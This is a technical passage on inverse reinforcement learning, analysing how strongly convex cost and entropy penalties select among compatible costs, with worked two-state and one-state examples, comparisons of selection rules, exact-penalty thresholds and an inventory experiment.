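Raising both weights together only adds a constant to the cost, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The curvature is positive when one weight rises and the other falls, so the behaviour fixes w₁ − w₂ at exactly 1, whereas the deterministic expert's behaviour showed only that w₁ ≥ w₂.

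Positive curvature can still be too small to be useful. If w₁ − w₂ were 10, the Hessian would be about 35 times smaller, because the expert would choose the worse action so rarely that the data would contain little evidence of how much worse it is.

Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the gap gives the flat directions curvature λ, but along them the penalty alone decides where the solution lies.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend Cao and colleagues' closed form from finitely many states and actions to general (Borel) spaces, including continuous ones, for problems with a fixed number of periods. Two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ by a shaping term plus a change on state-action pairs that the agent reaches with probability zero. All entropy-penalised agents share the same zero-probability sets, because none of them rules out an action, so these exceptions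 do not depend on the true reward. These sets consist of unreachable states in a finite problem, but in a continuous one they can also include a single exact steering angle. The earlier difficulty with unvisited states mostly disappears, at least with unlimited data, because an expert who starts in state 2 of the example will eventually reach state 1.

### Both penalties together

With a penalty on each side, the policy player minimises and the cost player maximises

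⟨μ − μ_E, c⟩ + τ × (average of Ω under μ) − (λ/2)‖c‖².

The apprentice is now unique whether or not the bounds on the cost class are active.

In the one-state problem, take τ = 1 and let the second action cost d more than the first. The apprentice then chooses the first action with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The stationarity condition for the cost is λc = μ − μ_E, as before. Both μ and μ_E sum to one, so the two costs sum to zero, which fixes the level. Subtracting the first entry from the second gives an equation for d:

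λd = (2m − 1) − tanh(d/2),

where m is the probability with which the expert takes the first action. For m = 0.8 and λ = 0.1 the solution is d ≈ 1.08, so the selected cost is about (−0.54, 0.54). The apprentice takes the first action about 75% of the time, slightly less often than the expert.

The next table compares the four combinations of penalties. Each entry is the difference d, with τ = 1 and λ = 0.1 where the penalties apply.

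| Penalties | Expert takes first action 80% of the time | Expert always takes first action | Level of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | anything from 0 up | free |
| Policy only | 1.386 | no finite solution | free |
| Cost only | 0 | 0 | fixed |
| Both | 1.08 | 2.13 | fixed |

On its own, a cost penalty centred at zero again selects the zero cost. With the policy penalty added, the best policy under the zero cost is uniform, and the 80% expert has a gap of 0.19. The cost player has to move away from zero to reduce this gap, so the analyst gets an informative cost without supplying a prior.

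The cost penalty gives a finite solution when the expert never takes the second action. Without it, the gap is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which falls toward zero as d grows but never reaches it. With λ = 0.1, the gap plus the penalty is smallest at d ≈ 2.13, where the apprentice takes the first action 89% of the time.

The same failure can occur when the record is short. An expert who takes the first action 80% of the time has an 11% chance of taking it ten times in a row. An analyst who saw only those ten choices would have no finite estimate of the cost without a penalty on it.

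Eliminating the cost, as before, leaves the policy player to minimise

τ × (average of Ω under μ) + ‖μ − μ_E‖²/(2λ).

This is maximum entropy with approximate matching, close to the relaxation that Ziebart and colleagues suggested. A smaller λ enforces the match more strictly. As λ approaches zero, d for the 80% expert approaches 1.386, a value determined by the behaviour and τ. For the expert who never takes the second action, d grows without limit, from 2.13 at λ = 0.1 to about 3.9 at λ = 0.01. The record shows that this expert avoids the second action, but the size of the recovered difference depends on the analyst's choice of λ.

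## Which cost the penalty selects

A strongly convex penalty always selects a unique cost, but the expert's behaviour determines only part of it. Where the behaviour does not distinguish between costs, the selected cost matches the prior cost ĉ.

### What the prior contributes

The stationarity condition, 2α(c\* − ĉ) = μ − μ_E, makes the change from the prior to the selected cost proportional to a difference between two occupancy measures. Both measures satisfy the flow constraint, so ⟨μ,Bv⟩ and ⟨μ_E,Bv⟩ are equal for every v. Hence

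⟨c\* − ĉ, Bv⟩ = 0 for every v.

The change from ĉ to c\* is perpendicular to every shaping term. Any cost splits in exactly one way into a shaping term and a remainder perpendicular to all shaping terms. The demonstrations can change only the remainder of ĉ, so c\* has the same shaping term as ĉ. This is still true with a policy penalty, because the cost player's condition stays the same.

In the two-state example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, because each step in state 1 costs 1. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that state 2 is the costly one.

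| | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior ĉ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaping term of ĉ | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Remainder of ĉ | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Selected cost c\* | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

These numbers hold for equal starting probabilities, no bounds on the cost and any α up to 1.25. The remainder gives the expert's policy the highest cost of any policy, so the penalised problem removes the remainder and leaves only a shaping term, under which every policy has the same cost. The selected cost is higher in state 2, even though the expert left state 1 and settled in state 2. If the two actions in state 1 swap effects, an agent minimising the selected cost stays in state 1, while an agent minimising the true cost goes to state 2.

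More demonstrations would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact μ_E. An estimate of μ_E from a short record usually violates the flow constraint, which gives the change a small shaping component, but that component is sampling error. Active bounds on the cost can also alter the shaping term, but the analyst chooses those bounds too.

The same holds for feature weights. If some combination of features equals a shaping term, the selected weights match the prior's in that direction. For example, with two states and one feature per state, the features sum to a constant, so w₁ + w₂ always equals the prior's ŵ₁ + ŵ₂.

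A useful prior therefore has to be right about the shaping term, which cannot be checked against behaviour in one environment. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) builds a prior from demonstrators ranked by expertise. The reference reward r̄(s,a) is higher for state-action pairs that appear in better demonstrators' records and zero for pairs that nobody demonstrated. The penalty is α times the average of (r − r̄)² over a weighted mixture of the records. The paper reports that the recovered rewards correlate strongly with the true ones on its benchmarks. But the prior treats a pair as good in itself because good demonstrators visit it. In the two-state example, it would reward the move out of state 1, which the expert makes only to reach state 2.

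### Exact imitation and the zero cost

As shown earlier, a cost penalty centred at zero selects the zero cost when there is no policy penalty. The stationarity condition then gives μ = μ_E, so the apprentice copies the expert perfectly, but the cost contains no information about the expert.

For any differentiable, strongly convex penalty ψ(c), the recovered cost c\* satisfies the stationarity condition ∇ψ(c\*) = μ − μ_E. If the apprentice matches the expert exactly, the gradient is zero and c\* is the minimiser of ψ, which can be computed without any demonstrations.

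Li and colleagues make both assumptions in their bound on reward error. Their objective, written for rewards, is

⟨μ_E − μ, r⟩ − H(π) − ψ(r),

where H is the entropy of the policy, the policy player minimises and the reward player maximises. The proof starts from ∇ψ(r\*) = μ_E − μ at the saddle point, takes exact matching as given and concludes that ∇ψ(r\*) = 0. The algebra is correct, but it forces r\* to be the minimiser of ψ. With ψ(r) = ½‖r‖², the reward is zero for every set of demonstrations.

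The policy must also be the best one for that reward. Under a zero reward, the best policy is the one with the highest entropy, so exact matching is possible only if the expert is that policy. For any other expert, the two assumptions contradict each other. A strongly convex ψ leaves a single reward, so the paper is wrong to describe r\* as unique up to shaping. That description would be right without the penalty.

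Li and colleagues test a method that does not rely on this theorem. They show that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations is equivalent to a form of inverse Q-learning with no strongly convex reward penalty. They use the fine-tuned model's log-probability of each token as that token's reward, which corresponds to setting v = 0 in the family of compatible costs. Because log-probabilities are never positive, maximising their sum favours short responses. To correct this, they subtract the token's log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through training.

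The subtraction changes the penalty under which the fine-tuned policy is optimal. If an agent receives the reward log π_SFT − log π_ref, where π_SFT is the fine-tuned policy and π_ref the checkpoint, and is penalized for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its own policy from π_ref, the terms in π_ref cancel and the agent does best by copying π_SFT. This is generally not true if the agent receives an ordinary entropy bonus instead. Models trained further on this reward outperformed the fine-tuned models on four instruction-following benchmarks, which is good evidence that the reward is useful, but not that the demonstrators were pursuing it.

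### Discriminators in adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation learning has the same problem. It trains a discriminator to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the apprentice's, and rewards the apprentice for pairs that look like the expert's. For a fixed apprentice, the best discriminator assigns each pair probability μ_E/(μ_E + μ) of coming from the expert. Once the apprentice matches the expert, this probability is ½ everywhere, so a reward computed from it is constant.

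Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, derive a closely related formula for a squared penalty averaged equally over the expert's and the apprentice's pairs. In terms of costs, the best reply is

c(s,a) = (1/κ) × [μ(s,a) − μ_E(s,a)] / [μ(s,a) + μ_E(s,a)],

where κ is the penalty weight. The cost always lies between −1/κ and 1/κ, and it is zero wherever the two measures agree.

An entropy penalty on the policy keeps the apprentice from matching the expert exactly, and the remaining mismatch determines the selected cost. In the earlier one-state problem with both penalties, the expert took the first action 80% of the time and the apprentice about 75%. The selected costs, −0.54 and 0.54, are the mismatch of 0.054 divided by λ = 0.1. An error of 0.01 in the apprentice's probabilities would therefore move each entry of the cost player's best reply by 0.1, so a policy can be accurate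 enough for imitation but too inaccurate for recovering the cost.

The level of the reward also matters when a task can end. Al-Hafez and colleagues note that adversarial methods implicitly give zero reward to absorbing states, which the process never leaves. The apprentice therefore gains by prolonging the task if all other rewards are positive, and by ending it early if they are all negative.

### Units and repeated features

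A quadratic penalty on feature weights depends on the units of the features. Suppose an expert chooses between two routes, the second of which is one kilometre and one minute longer. The expert takes the first route 80% of the time, so under the entropy model with τ = 1 the second costs 1.386 more. The behaviour determines this total but not how it is split between distance and time. Among the weights that give this total, a very small penalty centred at zero selects those with the smallest sum of squares.

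| Units of the features | Cost of an extra kilometre | Cost of an extra minute | Chance of taking a route that is one minute slower but no longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kilometres and minutes | 0.69 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Metres and minutes | 1.39 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Kilometres and seconds | 0.00 | 1.39 | 20% |

All three rows fit the observed choices perfectly. Measuring distance in metres multiplies the feature by 1,000, so the same cost per kilometre needs a weight 1,000 times smaller, and the squared penalty on that weight is a million times smaller. Minimising the penalty then puts almost the whole difference on distance.

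Repeating a feature has a similar effect. The penalty splits weight equally among identical features, so m copies with total weight w have a penalty proportional to w²/m. Listing the feature once and multiplying it by √m has the same effect.

An analyst can replace ‖w − ŵ‖² with (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ), where M is any positive definite matrix. Each M selects a unique cost, but different matrices generally select different costs. Standardising the features so that each has the same spread is equivalent to choosing a particular M.

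The penalty α‖c − ĉ‖² on the cost itself depends on how the model divides up the states, though not on the units of the features. If the analyst splits a state into two identical copies, its cost enters the sum twice. Weighting each square by the share of time spent on that state-action pair removes this effect, because the copies also split the time. But pairs that are never visited then carry no penalty.

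### Rules for choosing among costs

In inverse optimisation, the general form of such a choice is to minimise a function F(c), which expresses prior knowledge, over the costs that fit. Junca and Leiva start from this form. F can be the squared distance to ĉ or one of the other functions listed in the table.

In the table, m(s,a) is the margin, the extra cost of taking action a once in state s and then following the expert, compared with following the expert throughout. ρ_E is the undiscounted long-run share of time the expert spends on each state-action pair. ν is a reference policy the analyst chooses, and g is a known function of the state.

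| Rule | Formula | Is the cost unique? | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty | minimise λ‖c‖₁ − Σₛ minₐ m(s,a), with every m ≥ 0 and bounded c | not always | most costs are zero |
| Maximum-margin quadratic programme | minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σξ(s,a), with m ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 | yes | every alternative is worse by a common margin |
| Incenter | maximise the smallest angle between c and any cost outside the feasible cone | direction only, if the cone is solid | the cost lies well inside the cone |
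| Squared reward, expert's pairs | penalty κ Σ μ_E c² | only if the expert visits every pair | costs are small where the expert goes |
| Squared reward, mixed pairs | penalty (κ/2) Σ (μ_E + μ)c² | for a given policy, on pairs that either visits | costs are small where either goes |
| Least squares | minimise Σ ρ_E [−τ log π_E + Bv]² over v | yes, on pairs the expert visits | entropy-penalised expert, small costs |
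| Normalisation | require Σₐ ν(a\|s)c(s,a) = g(s) | yes | entropy-penalised expert, g is correct |
| Gaussian prior | minimise −log likelihood + ‖c − ĉ‖²/(2σ²) | yes, if the first term is convex | costs scatter independently around ĉ |

The minimum over a in the L1 rule, like the constraints on margins, covers only actions the expert doesn't take.

### Sparse costs

The L1 rule is Ng and Russell's linear programme for state-only costs. Its penalty, the L1 norm ‖c‖₁, favours costs with many zeros and is convex but not strictly convex. Komanduru and Honorio say that Ng and Russell chose their criteria to give the linear programme a unique solution, but the criteria don't guarantee one.

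In the two-state example with one cost per state, both margins equal ½(w₁ − w₂). The programme minimises λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) − (w₁ − w₂), with both costs between −K and K.

- For λ below 1, the solution is (K, −K), so the bound sets the size of the cost.
- For λ above 1, the solution is zero.
- At λ = 1, any w₁ from 0 to K with any w₂ from −K to 0 is a solution.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive a general formula for this critical weight, at or above which the zero reward is optimal. They recommend a weight just below it, which they regard as giving the simplest reward. In a 16-by-16 gridworld, they recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one. The optimal policy under the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. Since the constraints make the expert's policy optimal, the disagreements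 are probably ties between equally good actions.

If the expert switches between conflicting goals, the programme is likely to return zero. Zhu and colleagues then divide the record into parts and fit a separate reward to each, requiring the expert to be optimal only among the states visited in that part.

Komanduru and Honorio exclude the zero cost by minimising ‖c‖₁ subject to a margin of at least 1 everywhere. The solution is still not always unique. In the example, the margin requires w₁ − w₂ ≥ 2, and every pair (t, t − 2) with t between 0 and 2 attains the minimum L1 norm of 2.

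### Margins and centres

Squaring the norm breaks that tie, because among pairs with w₁ − w₂ = 2, only (1, −1) has the smallest sum of squares. Junca and Leiva attribute the maximum-margin approach to a 2006 paper by Ratliff and colleagues. The soft-margin formula in the table follows *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, where ξ(s,a) is the shortfall from the required margin and C is the weight on that shortfall. The squared norm makes w unique, and w determines the margins and therefore the shortfalls. In the example, the solution is (1, −1) for C ≥ 1 and (C, −C) for C < 1.

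The zero cost incurs no penalty on w, but it is penalised for every shortfall from the required margin of 1, so the programme does not need a prior to avoid it. This margin is the same for a trivial mistake and a disastrous one, and it applies even to an action that is actually as good as the expert's.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues choose the incenter, the direction in the feasible cone with the largest angle to the boundary. Each demonstration contributes faces to the cone, so a cost far from all of them is likely to stay feasible if noise in the data shifts a face. They contrast it with Besbes and colleagues' circumcenter, which protects against the worst possible true cost by minimising the largest angle to any cost in the cone. Computing the circumcenter is NP-hard in general, whereas the incenter has a tractable convex formulation.

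For an MDP with unrestricted costs, the circumcenter is also not unique. The cone contains every shaping term and its negative, so every direction is at least 90° from some member. For many directions, the largest angle to any member is exactly 90°, so they all tie. The incenter is unique up to scale if the cone is solid, as it is for a deterministic expert who visits every state. If the expert mixes actions, the cone is flat, so every feasible cost lies on its boundary and all of them tie.

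With all four costs free in the two-state example, the maximum-margin programme makes staying in state 1 and moving from state 2 equally bad. The incenter makes moving from state 2 about 1.5 times as bad as staying in state 1, because it measures distance from each face by angle. Both rules give a unique direction, but the expert's behaviour provides no evidence for either ratio. Both also discard the shaping term, as a penalty centred at zero would.

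### Squared-reward penalties

*IQ-Learn* works with Q-functions, each of which implies a reward, and penalises the square of that reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that adding a shaping term to the reward leaves the objective unchanged apart from the penalty. The choice among rewards that differ by shaping therefore depends only on the penalty, and the note calls this choice a preference, not statistical identification.

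The uniqueness proof in *IQ-Learn* requires a strongly convex penalty. A penalty averaged over only the expert's state-action pairs doesn't meet this requirement, because it has no curvature on pairs the expert never visits. Under this penalty, the cost player's best reply is (μ − μ_E)/(2κμ_E), which grows without limit as μ_E approaches zero while μ stays positive. Al-Hafez and colleagues trace unstable training to this kind of unbounded reward. They note that practical versions of *IQ-Learn* for continuous control already average over both the expert's and the apprentice's pairs, which bounds the reward.

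They also show that, apart from the entropy term, the objective with the mixed penalty is equivalent to a least-squares problem with target rewards of 1/κ on the expert's state-action pairs and −1/κ on the apprentice's. The targets label who produced each pair, and κ sets their scale. If the apprentice matches the expert, every pair carries both labels equally often, so the best-fitting reward is zero.

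### Costs built from the expert's policy

For an entropy-penalised expert, every compatible cost has the form −τ log π_E + Bv, so choosing a cost means choosing v. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the v that makes the cost smallest in mean square over the expert's long-run behaviour. The solution is unique because the shaping term Bv is at least 1 − γ times as large as v in this norm, so different functions v give different costs. Belomestny and colleagues call the result a canonical representative of the compatible rewards and say that it does not remove the ambiguity without an additional criterion.

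A similar rule arises from using a policy penalty and a cost penalty centred at ĉ and letting α go to zero. It selects the compatible cost nearest to ĉ. When ĉ = 0, this is the least-squares cost with equal weights on all pairs instead of weights ρ_E.

The least-squares rule is also statistically stable. It takes −τ log π_E and subtracts its projection onto the shaping terms. This subtraction cannot enlarge an error in the estimated log-policy, measured in the norm that defines the projection.

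Economists usually fix v with an assumption about the cost of one action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) covers a broad class of such normalisations by setting the average cost under a reference policy ν to g(s) in each state s. When g = 0, the chosen action has zero cost if ν always takes that action, and the costs of the actions in each state sum to zero if ν is uniform.

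Averaging the formula for compatible costs over ν gives one equation per state:

g(s) = Σₐ ν(a|s) [ −τ log π_E(a|s) + (Bv)(s,a) ].

This is the Bellman equation for following ν, with v as the unknown, and it has exactly one bounded solution. With Q and V the value functions of ν for the cost −τ log π_E − g, the selected cost is

c(s,a) = g(s) + Q(s,a) − V(s).

The assumption can be reasonable. An outside option, such as buying nothing, may plausibly have no immediate cost.

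The choice of rule affects predictions once the transitions change. In the two-state example with τ = 1, each of the costs below reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. Suppose the two actions in state 1 then swap effects. The last column gives the predicted chance of going from state 1 to state 2 under each cost after this change.

| Rule | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 | Goes to state 2 |
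| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True cost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| v = 0 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 38% |
| Least squares | 0.37 | −0.03 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 43% |
| Staying costs 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 16% |
| Moving costs 0 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | 46% |

Setting the cost of staying to zero gives the worst prediction in this example because the true cost of staying is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. If the analyst knew these two values and used them as g, the same normalisation would return the true cost.

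### The Gaussian prior

A quadratic penalty also corresponds to a normal prior on the cost. Suppose that, before seeing any behaviour, the analyst treats each entry of the cost as normally distributed around ĉ with variance σ². The negative logarithm of this prior density is ‖c − ĉ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant.

In a one-state problem with n independent choices by an entropy-penalised expert, the negative log-likelihood is nG(c)/τ plus a constant, where the gap G includes the policy penalty and uses the observed frequencies. Multiplying the sum by τ/n shows that the most probable cost minimises

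G(c) + α‖c − ĉ‖², with α = τ/(2nσ²).

This is the quadratic-penalty problem. The earlier example with λ = 0.1 and τ = 1 corresponds to ten choices and a prior variance of 1. If the expert takes the first action all ten times, the most probable cost difference is therefore 2.13, as in that example. The dependence on units can also be understood through the prior, since changing a feature's units without changing the penalty changes the prior variance of its effect.

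Unlike a single selected cost, the full posterior distribution also shows how uncertain the cost is. The likelihood does not depend on the shaping term, and under this prior the shaping term is independent of the remainder. So demonstrations can narrow the distribution of the remainder, but the shaping term keeps the prior distribution the analyst chose.

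## How strong the penalty should be

The Gaussian prior gives a formula for the penalty weight α, but only if the analyst knows how randomly the expert acts and how uncertain the prior cost ĉ is. Otherwise the analyst has to choose α, which controls how far the selected cost c\* moves from ĉ to fit the expert's behaviour.

### The two limits

As α grows, c\* approaches the prior ĉ. By the stationarity condition, the distance between them is ‖μ − μ_E‖/(2α), which is at most about 0.71/α because two occupancy measures are never more than √2 apart. If ĉ lies inside the cost class, c\* equals ĉ at a finite α only when the expert is optimal under ĉ. Otherwise, a small step away from ĉ can reduce the gap in proportion to the step's length, while raising the penalty only in proportion to the length squared.

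As α falls to zero, c\* approaches the inverse-feasible cost nearest the prior, which we can call c°. Since c\* minimises the whole objective,

α‖c\* − ĉ‖² + G(c\*) ≤ α‖c° − ĉ‖²,

because G(c°) = 0. So c\* is never further from the prior than c° is, and its gap is at most α‖c° − ĉ‖², which vanishes with α. Any limit must then be inverse-feasible and at least as close to ĉ as c°, and only c° is. If the class contains no inverse-feasible cost, the same argument leads to the cost nearest ĉ among those with the smallest gap.

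### Reaching the limit at a positive weight

In the one-state example, the expert always takes the first action and the prior is (0.5, −0.1). The best way to reduce the gap is to lower the first cost and raise the second by the same amount t. The objective is then 2αt² + 0.6 − 2t until the costs meet at t = 0.3. Without that limit, the minimum would be at t = 1/(2α), which is at least 0.3 whenever α ≤ 5/3. Every such α therefore gives c\* = (0.2, 0.2).

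| α | Selected cost c\* | Expert's gap | Apprentice takes second action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 6% |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 60% |
| 5/3 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 100% |
| 2.5 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.2 | 100% |
| 10 | (0.45, −0.05) | 0.5 | 100% |

Increasing α changes only the apprentice until the threshold, after which the apprentice stays fixed and the cost moves back towards the prior. At α = 2.5 the expert is suboptimal by 0.2 under the selected cost, even though this expert never varies and an inverse-feasible cost is available.

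A penalty is exact if, for every small enough positive weight, the penalised solution also solves the original problem. Mangasarian and Meyer (1979), in *Nonlinear Perturbation of Linear Programs*, proved that convex penalties on linear programmes are exact under mild conditions. If the penalty is strictly convex, the penalised solution is the original solution with the smallest penalty. The unpenalised inverse problem is a linear programme in c and v when the cost class is bounded by flat faces, as it is for costs between −1 and 1. The theorem then determines which cost is recovered but, as before, not necessarily which v.

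The proof relies on the gap having a kink. Suppose the gap rises by at least κ for each unit of distance from the inverse-feasible set. A cost at distance d from that set then has a gap of at least κd, while its penalty is lower than that of c° by at most 2α‖c° − ĉ‖d. Leaving the set therefore never pays if

α ≤ κ/(2‖c° − ĉ‖).

In the example, κ = √2 and ‖c° − ĉ‖ = 0.3√2, which gives 5/3 again. The formula also implies that a worse prior needs a smaller α, because the data have to move the cost further.

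Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, extended the theory to convex problems in general. Their selection problem here is to minimise ‖c − ĉ‖² over the costs with the smallest possible gap. The penalty is exact if and only if this problem has a Lagrange multiplier, and the threshold is one over the smallest such multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the squared distance falls as a small extra gap is allowed. In the example, allowing a gap of g reduces the smallest squared distance from the prior to (0.6 − g)²/2, so a small gap reduces it by about 0.6g. Accepting that gap is worthwhile only if 0.6α > 1.

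### When the penalty is not exact

Exactness can fail when the class has a curved boundary. Friedlander and Tseng give the example of minimising x₂ subject to x₁² ≤ x₂, with a penalty that pulls both coordinates towards 1. The unpenalised solution is (0, 0). Moving along the curve to a small x₁ = t raises the objective by only t² but reduces the penalty roughly in proportion to t, so at every positive penalty weight, a small enough move lowers the penalised objective.

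The penalty remains exact on a Euclidean ball of costs centred at zero, even though the ball is also curved. The inverse-feasible costs form a cone, and projecting a vector onto a cone never makes it longer, so the point in the cone nearest to any cost in the ball is also in the ball. The gap therefore rises as steeply as it does without the ball.

An entropy penalty on the policy removes the kink. The gap is then smooth and, at least near its minimisers, grows like the square of the distance from them. Friedlander and Tseng show that when growth is quadratic, the distance from the penalised solution to the solution set is at most proportional to the penalty weight. For the earlier expert who takes the first action 80% of the time, the selected difference is below its limit of 1.386 by 0.31 at λ = 0.1 and by 0.04 at λ = 0.01. It does not reach the limit at any positive λ.

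Entropy can also serve as the penalty on cost weights that must sum to one. Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Average-Case Thresholds for Exact Regularization of Linear Programs* that this penalty is never exact, because its slope becomes infinite at the corners, where the solutions of linear programmes usually lie. For the earlier expert who stays in both states, with the unit of cost B set so that the expert's gap is ¼ under cost A and ⅛ under cost B, the unpenalised solution puts no weight on A. A squared penalty centred at equal weights gives exactly this answer for α up to 1/16. An entropy penalty puts 12% of the weight on A at α = 1/16, and some weight on A at every smaller positive α.

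### Finding the threshold

These results are hard to apply because the threshold depends on the solution. To compute it from Friedlander and Tseng's formula, the analyst must solve the unpenalised problem and then the selection problem, which already yields c°.

For linear programmes with a squared penalty, González-Sanz and Nutz (2025), in *Quantitative Convergence of Quadratically Regularized Linear Programs*, derive an explicit formula, but it too contains the unknown solution. Their theorem applies directly to the apprentice's side of the game. With the cost eliminated, the apprentice minimises ⟨μ,ĉ⟩ + ‖μ − μ_E‖²/(4α), a linear programme with a squared penalty that weakens as α grows. Above some finite α, the apprentice is therefore exactly optimal under the prior. Let μ̂ be the occupancy measure nearest to μ_E among those optimal under ĉ. If the bounds on the cost class have no effect,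 the threshold is

½ × the largest value of ⟨μ̂ − μ_E, μ̂ − μ⟩ / ⟨μ − μ̂, ĉ⟩,

where μ ranges over the deterministic policies that are not optimal under ĉ. In the example this is ½ × 2/0.6 = 5/3, the same weight at which the cost starts to move. In larger problems the cost can leave the inverse-feasible set at a smaller α than this.

Ordinary planning under the prior finds the lowest expected cost, but the formula also requires a search over all deterministic policies, which Friedlander and colleagues call computationally prohibitive. A simpler bound from González-Sanz and Nutz implies that the apprentice is optimal under the prior whenever α ≥ 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in expected cost under ĉ between the best deterministic policies and the next best. At such weights, the demonstrations can only affect the choice among policies that are optimal under the prior.

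Thresholds tend to shrink as problems grow. Friedlander and colleagues study linear programmes with random objectives over vectors with n entries, each between −1 and 1. With a squared penalty, they prove that the expected threshold is at least 1/(4n) and that this is the right order. The bound from González-Sanz and Nutz is only of order 1/n². The objective in the inverse problem comes from the expert's behaviour and is not random in this way, but the threshold also shrinks in a simple case. Suppose there are N separate copies of the one-state problem, and the process starts in each with probability 1/N and stays there. Each copy's gap is then weighted by 1/N, but its penalty is not reduced. The threshold is therefore 5/(3N), or about 0.017 for 100 copies.

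The right α also depends on the units of cost. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the gap by 100 and the squared distance by 10,000, so α has to be 100 times smaller to give the same answer. A value that worked in one problem is therefore a poor guide to the right value in another.

An analyst can check whether a given α is small enough. If the smallest possible gap is zero and the solution at some α has zero gap, Friedlander and Tseng's theorem implies that this solution is c° and that every smaller α gives the same cost. The analyst can therefore keep halving α until the gap is zero. However, a numerical solver returns only a small gap, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

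Censor, Moursi and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized Nonsmooth Newton Algorithms for Best Approximation with Applications*, give a more systematic test for linear programmes. As the weight changes, the penalised solution follows a path of straight segments. Their method calculates where the current segment ends, moves to that point and repeats. When a segment has no end, the method has reached the solution of the original programme. It works less well when many variables and their multipliers are both zero, because the steps can become very short.

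### When the expert makes mistakes

An exact penalty selects a cost that makes the recorded behaviour optimal, including any mistakes in it. Suppose the expert takes the first action 70% of the time and the second 30%, and the prior cost is (−0.1, 0.5), so the second action costs 0.6 more. Because the expert uses both actions, exact optimality requires them to have equal costs. For α up to 0.5, the selected cost is (0.2, 0.2). At α = 1 it is (0.05, 0.35), which keeps half of the prior difference and puts the expert's expected cost 0.09 above the optimum.

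Whether the tie is an improvement depends on why the expert mixes actions, which can't be determined from the record. A small α corrects a wrong prior if the expert is indifferent between the actions, but it erases a correct prior if the second action is a mistake that the expert makes 30% of the time.

The strong convexity inequality shows how much damage mistakes can do. Let c_true be the true cost, and suppose it belongs to the class. Comparing the objective at c_true and at c\* gives

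‖c\* − c_true‖² + ‖c\* − ĉ‖² ≤ ‖ĉ − c_true‖² + [G(c_true) − G(c\*)]/α.

If the expert is optimal, G(c_true) is zero, so the selected cost is at least as close to the true cost as the prior is, for any α. If the expert is suboptimal, the selected cost's squared error can exceed the prior's by up to G(c_true)/α. In the 70–30 example, suppose the prior is the true cost. The expert's gap G(c_true) is then 0.18, and the squared error is 0.18 at α = 0.5 and 0.045 at α = 1.

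A larger α also reduces the effect of sampling error, because an error of δ in μ_E moves the selected cost by at most δ/(2α). The next table shows the 70–30 example with 100 independent observations, and its last column gives the approximate standard deviation of the selected difference across repeated samples.

| α | Selected cost | Difference between actions | Sampling variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
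| 0.25 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | almost none |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.35) | 0.30 | 0.046 |
| 2 | (−0.025, 0.425) | 0.45 | 0.023 |
| No limit | (−0.1, 0.5) | 0.60 | none |

Doubling α from 1 to 2 halves the sampling variation but moves the difference further from zero, its value with perfect data. The first row shows that δ/(2α) is only a worst case. At α = 0.25, the costs tie as long as the second action makes up at least 15% of the sample, which is almost certain. The kink that makes the penalty exact therefore also almost always keeps sampling noise from affecting the difference.

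If the expert is optimal, the analyst can reduce both errors by lowering α more slowly than 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. The sampling error is at most of order 1/(α√n), so it still vanishes, and the selected cost approaches c°. If the expert makes mistakes, the same schedule leads to a cost that encodes them as preferences.

### Junca and Leiva's inventory experiments

Junca and Leiva tested the penalty on an inventory problem in which a shop holds up to 15 units of one product. Each period the shop orders stock, which arrives at once, and then faces random demand averaging 10 units. The true cost is 3 per unit ordered plus 0.5 per unit held, minus 15 per unit sold, and the discount factor is 0.9. The optimal policy restocks to 14 units. The expert acts as if ordering costs 5 and holding costs 8, and so keeps too little stock.

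Junca and Leiva chose the prior's parameters, (4, 2, 14), without looking at the expert's behaviour. They set α = 0.1 and used 10,000 iterations per run. The learned cost has a separate entry for each of the 136 state-action pairs, so they summarised it by fitting the three parameters to it by least squares.

| | Ordering | Holding | Selling price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True cost | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
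| Cost the expert acts on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Recovered | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The estimated ordering cost moved most of the way to the truth, and the estimated selling price moved slightly towards it. The estimated holding cost moved away from the truth, from 2 to 2.3, in the direction of the expert's mistake. The method cannot distinguish that mistake from a genuine dislike of holding stock. The improvement in the ordering cost is harder to explain, since the expert acts as if the cost were 5, but the estimate fell below the prior value of 4.

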